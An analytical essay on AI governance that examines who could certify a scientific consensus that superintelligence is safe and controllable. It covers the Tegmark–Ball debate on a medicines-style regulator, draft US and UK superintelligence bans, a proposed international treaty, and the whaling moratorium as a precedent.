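Other experts think superintelligence is far off. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that LeCun believes language is only a small part of intelligence and that superintelligence will not be built on language models (Hansard, 2026). Doubt about current methods was once common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. That share may well be lower after the progress of 2026.

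Sceptics who think superintelligence is decades away might agree that it will be safe because there is time to prepare, which would be a poor reason to lift a ban now. But excluding them would bias the result the other way, since researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable worry more about existential risk and alignment. It would be better to ask all respondents whether superintelligence would be safe and controllable if a developer built it within five years under specified rules. Sceptics could then assess the same scenario as everyone else, or reply that they can't judge.

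### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Suppose n experts each estimate a risk, and every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10 independent estimates, and even polling a million experts would not raise the number above 10.

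AI researchers could make the same errors for many reasons. The UN panel notes that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so scientists elsewhere depend on tests by a few companies and institutes. Researchers may also share funders. Arguments spread too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the case that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity to 12 speakers. If they all rely on the same flawed premise, they are all wrong, as 12 optimists would be if they all trusted the same flawed safety test.

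The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that agreement indicates knowledge when people share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence support the conclusion, and those who agree are socially diverse. Diversity helps because people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes. From the 1930s to the 1950s, many geologists in the US, Britain and Australia dismissed continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists at the time could have found a confident majority that wrongly rejected the theory.

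Oreskes trusts scientific consensus but advises humility about which claims will last. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers replies that such humility is absurd if it means doubting that the Sun is a star or that smoking causes cancer. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* explains the reasoning behind the 95% criterion: no single scientist can master all the direct evidence for a large claim, so the judgement of the whole community serves as evidence too. This works only if its members have, between them, examined the direct evidence. Scientists did that for smoking over decades, with real patients, but can't yet do it for a superintelligence.

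## Who would declare that consensus exists

Scientists can advise, through a poll or a panel report, that the consensus condition has been met, but only a body with legal authority can lift the ban. That body may also reject their advice, or lift the ban without asking them. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel could only advise such a body. A regulator, a minister, a legislature or a council of governments would have to certify that consensus exists.

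### A regulator like the one for medicines

Tegmark would choose a regulator. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, he defended the Statement by proposing an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines. A company that wanted to release a powerful system would first measure its benefits and harms. Independent experts with no financial stake would then weigh them and approve or reject the system. Tegmark argued that such a law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government, and require the company to show that its system won't cause them.

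His main example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that he said had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. In fact, it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, would not approve the drug on the evidence that the company had sent. The real history supports him better than his version does, because Kelsey did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous.

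Tegmark's model keeps the Statement's burden of proof but drops the broad consensus. A small panel would decide on one product at a time, regardless of what most other scientists thought. The model also moves the test from development to release, since drug companies make a medicine and try it on people before they ask to sell it. A company that measured the harms of a superintelligence this way would have to build it first. Tegmark's example of nuclear power fits the Statement better because, by his account, a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

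Ball replied that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation regulator checks many narrow claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than making manufacturers prove that a plane won't crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write equivalent claims for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the government should set the overall target and let companies work out how to meet it. But a target is useful only if someone can calculate whether a design meets it. Reactor engineers can do this by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

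Ball also worried about who would sit on the panel and what they would be asked. He imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but he said its results wouldn't concern him much, because he expected the justices to clear a useful model. A panel of union representatives and other interested groups, asked about jobs and the economy as well, might block the same model. Tegmark agreed that the signatories had many reasons for signing. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. The risk that broader questions would block useful models seems a good reason to ask the certifier only about catastrophe.

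Ball also objected that regulators lock in the assumptions of their founders. The FDA looks for average effects in large populations, which he thinks suits personalised treatments badly, and the people who run clinical trials have an interest in keeping the system as it is. Nathan Labenz, who signed the Statement and introduced *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the debate, conceded part of this. He dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, and thinks the analogy's popularity supports Ball's point that the Statement will be hard to turn into policy.

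Some supporters of a ban reject licensing for the opposite reason. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application for a superintelligence, so licensing would have much the same result as a ban.

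Ball would mostly let companies release their systems, let courts award damages for harm, and base standards on experience. He accepted that liability works badly for the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. But he suspected that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Relying on their restraint in effect makes each developer its own certifier. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known what it would do.

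A regulator with good advisers may still reject their advice. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although almost none of its outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit convincing. An AI regulator could likewise approve a superintelligence that most scientists thought unsafe, unless the law required their agreement.

### What the draft laws put in place of the condition

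The main drafts of 2025 and 2026 leave the decision to politicians. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The same month the MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that began as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit of Yudkowsky and Soares, had published a draft treaty.

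| Draft | Definition of superintelligence | What would end the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 (data centres) | None | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centres, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Repeal (the sponsors call the ban permanent) | Congress |
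| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | Not needed: it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | A new department is fully staffed and has set rules | The department |
| ControlAI's draft | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it could overpower or evade the state | Repeal (no lifting clause) | Parliament |
| Draft treaty | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Developers can build superintelligence safely | A council that starts with the US and China |

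S. 4214 comes closest to the Statement, because its findings quote both conditions, including the words "will be done", but its moratorium uses a different test. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective", a phrase used in drug regulation. The laws would also have to share the gains from AI with workers, prevent job losses, and protect consumers and the climate from the effects of data centres. Scientists would have no formal role. A later Congress could also end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, because no Congress can bind a later one.

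Six months after quoting the consensus condition, Sanders proposed a ban without it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent and only the pause on advanced AI as temporary. Some of the bill's supporters may want a less permanent ban. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

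The bill would also ban more than the Statement would, since a system would only have to beat human performance in most domains. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, even included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models might already do. Ball had predicted this problem in the debate, describing a future AI that had solved mathematics and wrote better code than anyone but posed no risk of taking over. That system could well count as superintelligence under the bill.

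A board of AI experts would give the new department independent scientific and technical advice. Its members might help decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, but the ban would continue even if they all concluded that superintelligence had become safe. The pause on advanced AI, by contrast, could end once staff were hired and rules were issued, without any finding about safety. Safety would be judged later, one system at a time. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment.

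This part of the bill resembles Tegmark's regulator, except that its head would be a political appointee, a cabinet secretary nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In the week that Sanders and Casar published the bill, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president with that view might well choose a secretary who would approve systems quickly. This is hypothetical for now, because both American bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Fortune judged the September bill unlikely to pass.

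Evidence of safety would count for even less under the British draft. ControlAI defines superintelligence by its ability to subvert or neutralise the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police, whatever its intentions. Strong evidence that a system was benevolent would therefore probably not exempt it from the ban. Developers could not cite intended benefits or voluntary safety codes as a defence in court. When judges assessed whether a developer had been reckless, they would give no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed.

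Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions that stop AI systems from getting much better at dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulation. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament the evidence that they are adequate and go no further than necessary. This assessment would then have to be reviewed at least every six months. It would resemble a public safety case for the claim that nobody is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft would also outlaw AI research that AI systems conduct with substantial autonomy, including work on evaluation methods. That could slow the safety research on which any later consensus would depend.

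One proposal in the House of Lords debate of 29 January 2026 was for a commission modelled on the Warnock committee. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired that committee from 1982 to 1984, when British law had no rules for research on human embryos. The committee recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation and a licensing authority. Parliament enacted both in 1990, and the authority then decided individual applications. A similar commission could help with questions the Statement leaves open, such as which harms "safely" covers and how much risk is tolerable, because these are partly moral. But it would not establish a scientific consensus. Parliament acted on the Warnock committee's recommendations even though several of its members had dissented on embryo research.

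The Lords debate also included the claim that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Enforcement matters to a national certifier too, because the Statement's forecast is about developers everywhere, while the offences in ControlAI's draft apply only to activities in the UK. The draft therefore obliges the Home Secretary to seek a treaty. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

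### Who could lift an international ban

Scher and colleagues say their treaty describes what the Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members and room for other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Nobody could train an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the treaty's limit but below the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause.

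The parties could change these limits after the treaty took effect. They would probably need to lower them over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. To keep the treaty flexible, Scher and colleagues want only a few governments to decide on changes. But a council that can tighten the limits quickly can presumably loosen them quickly too. If the United States and China were its only members, it could do little unless both agreed, and no other government could stop them if they did.

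A minority of the International Whaling Commission's members can keep its moratorium on commercial whaling in place, whatever the scientists recommend. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. They promised to keep the decision under review on scientific advice and to consider other limits by 1990. But under the whaling convention, any change to the limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so with 32 such votes, nine members could block it.

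The commission's Scientific Committee spent years developing a method for setting safe catches. The method calculates a limit from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. The scientists used computer simulations to test how well it worked when those data contained errors. They recommended it unanimously, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the member governments accepted the method in principle but refused to use it until they had agreed on inspection and enforcement. Talks on those rules stalled in the 2000s, and the moratorium is still in force.

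This was partly a case of politicians ignoring science. Some governments opposed whaling on moral grounds and would have voted against any catch, however safe. But governments also had a factual reason to delay. In 1993 Russian scientists disclosed that Soviet fleets had hidden catches of more than 100,000 whales. Even with a method for setting safe catch limits, governments needed to know that whalers would obey them. The consensus condition raises the same problem, because scientists could agree that superintelligence can be built safely without knowing whether developers will build it that way.

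The whaling moratorium also shows that countries may resume a banned activity if they think the scientific condition has been met. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Whale populations can survive some hunting by two countries, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one country left. A certifier that never accepted good evidence could therefore be dangerous too, especially if it drove out a government able to build the technology.

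A national ban would be easier to lift. A British government with a majority in Parliament could repeal even a "permanent" one without consulting scientists. A rule that made a ban easy to tighten but required a large majority to loosen it would protect better against hasty repeal. However, only a treaty or a constitution could make the rule itself hard to repeal.

### The objection about concentrated power

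Ball is more afraid of tyranny than of a rogue superintelligence. In the debate he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though according to Labenz, Ball later said he had made the number up on the spot. Ball argued that under a ban only an officially approved group could do the experiments needed to find out whether superintelligence is safe, which would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. If governments ran the group together, they would form what he called a "global governmental cartel".

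His nightmare is a state in which a few people control a tool of violence without real democratic legitimacy. Below them is a middle class with legal protections, and below that a large underclass with little control over their own lives. He thinks that AI could lead to this in any case, and that many forms of regulation, including licensing, make it substantially more likely.

Tegmark's regulator would partly avoid this problem, because any company could apply for approval and none would have an exclusive right to build. The power to approve would still be concentrated, which is why he wants the experts to have no financial stake in the companies. He also pointed out that some critics of superintelligence, including Sanders, fear it because it would concentrate power among a small group in San Francisco. If they are right, refusing to create a certifier would not prevent the outcome Ball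 fears.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more. Their council would stop everyone, including the US and China, from building superintelligence, and those two countries would each have their own means of checking on the other. This answer is reasonable while the ban lasts, since the power to forbid a technology is less dangerous than sole possession of it. It is much weaker when the ban is to be lifted, because most of the companies able to build superintelligence would be based in the two countries whose governments declared it safe.
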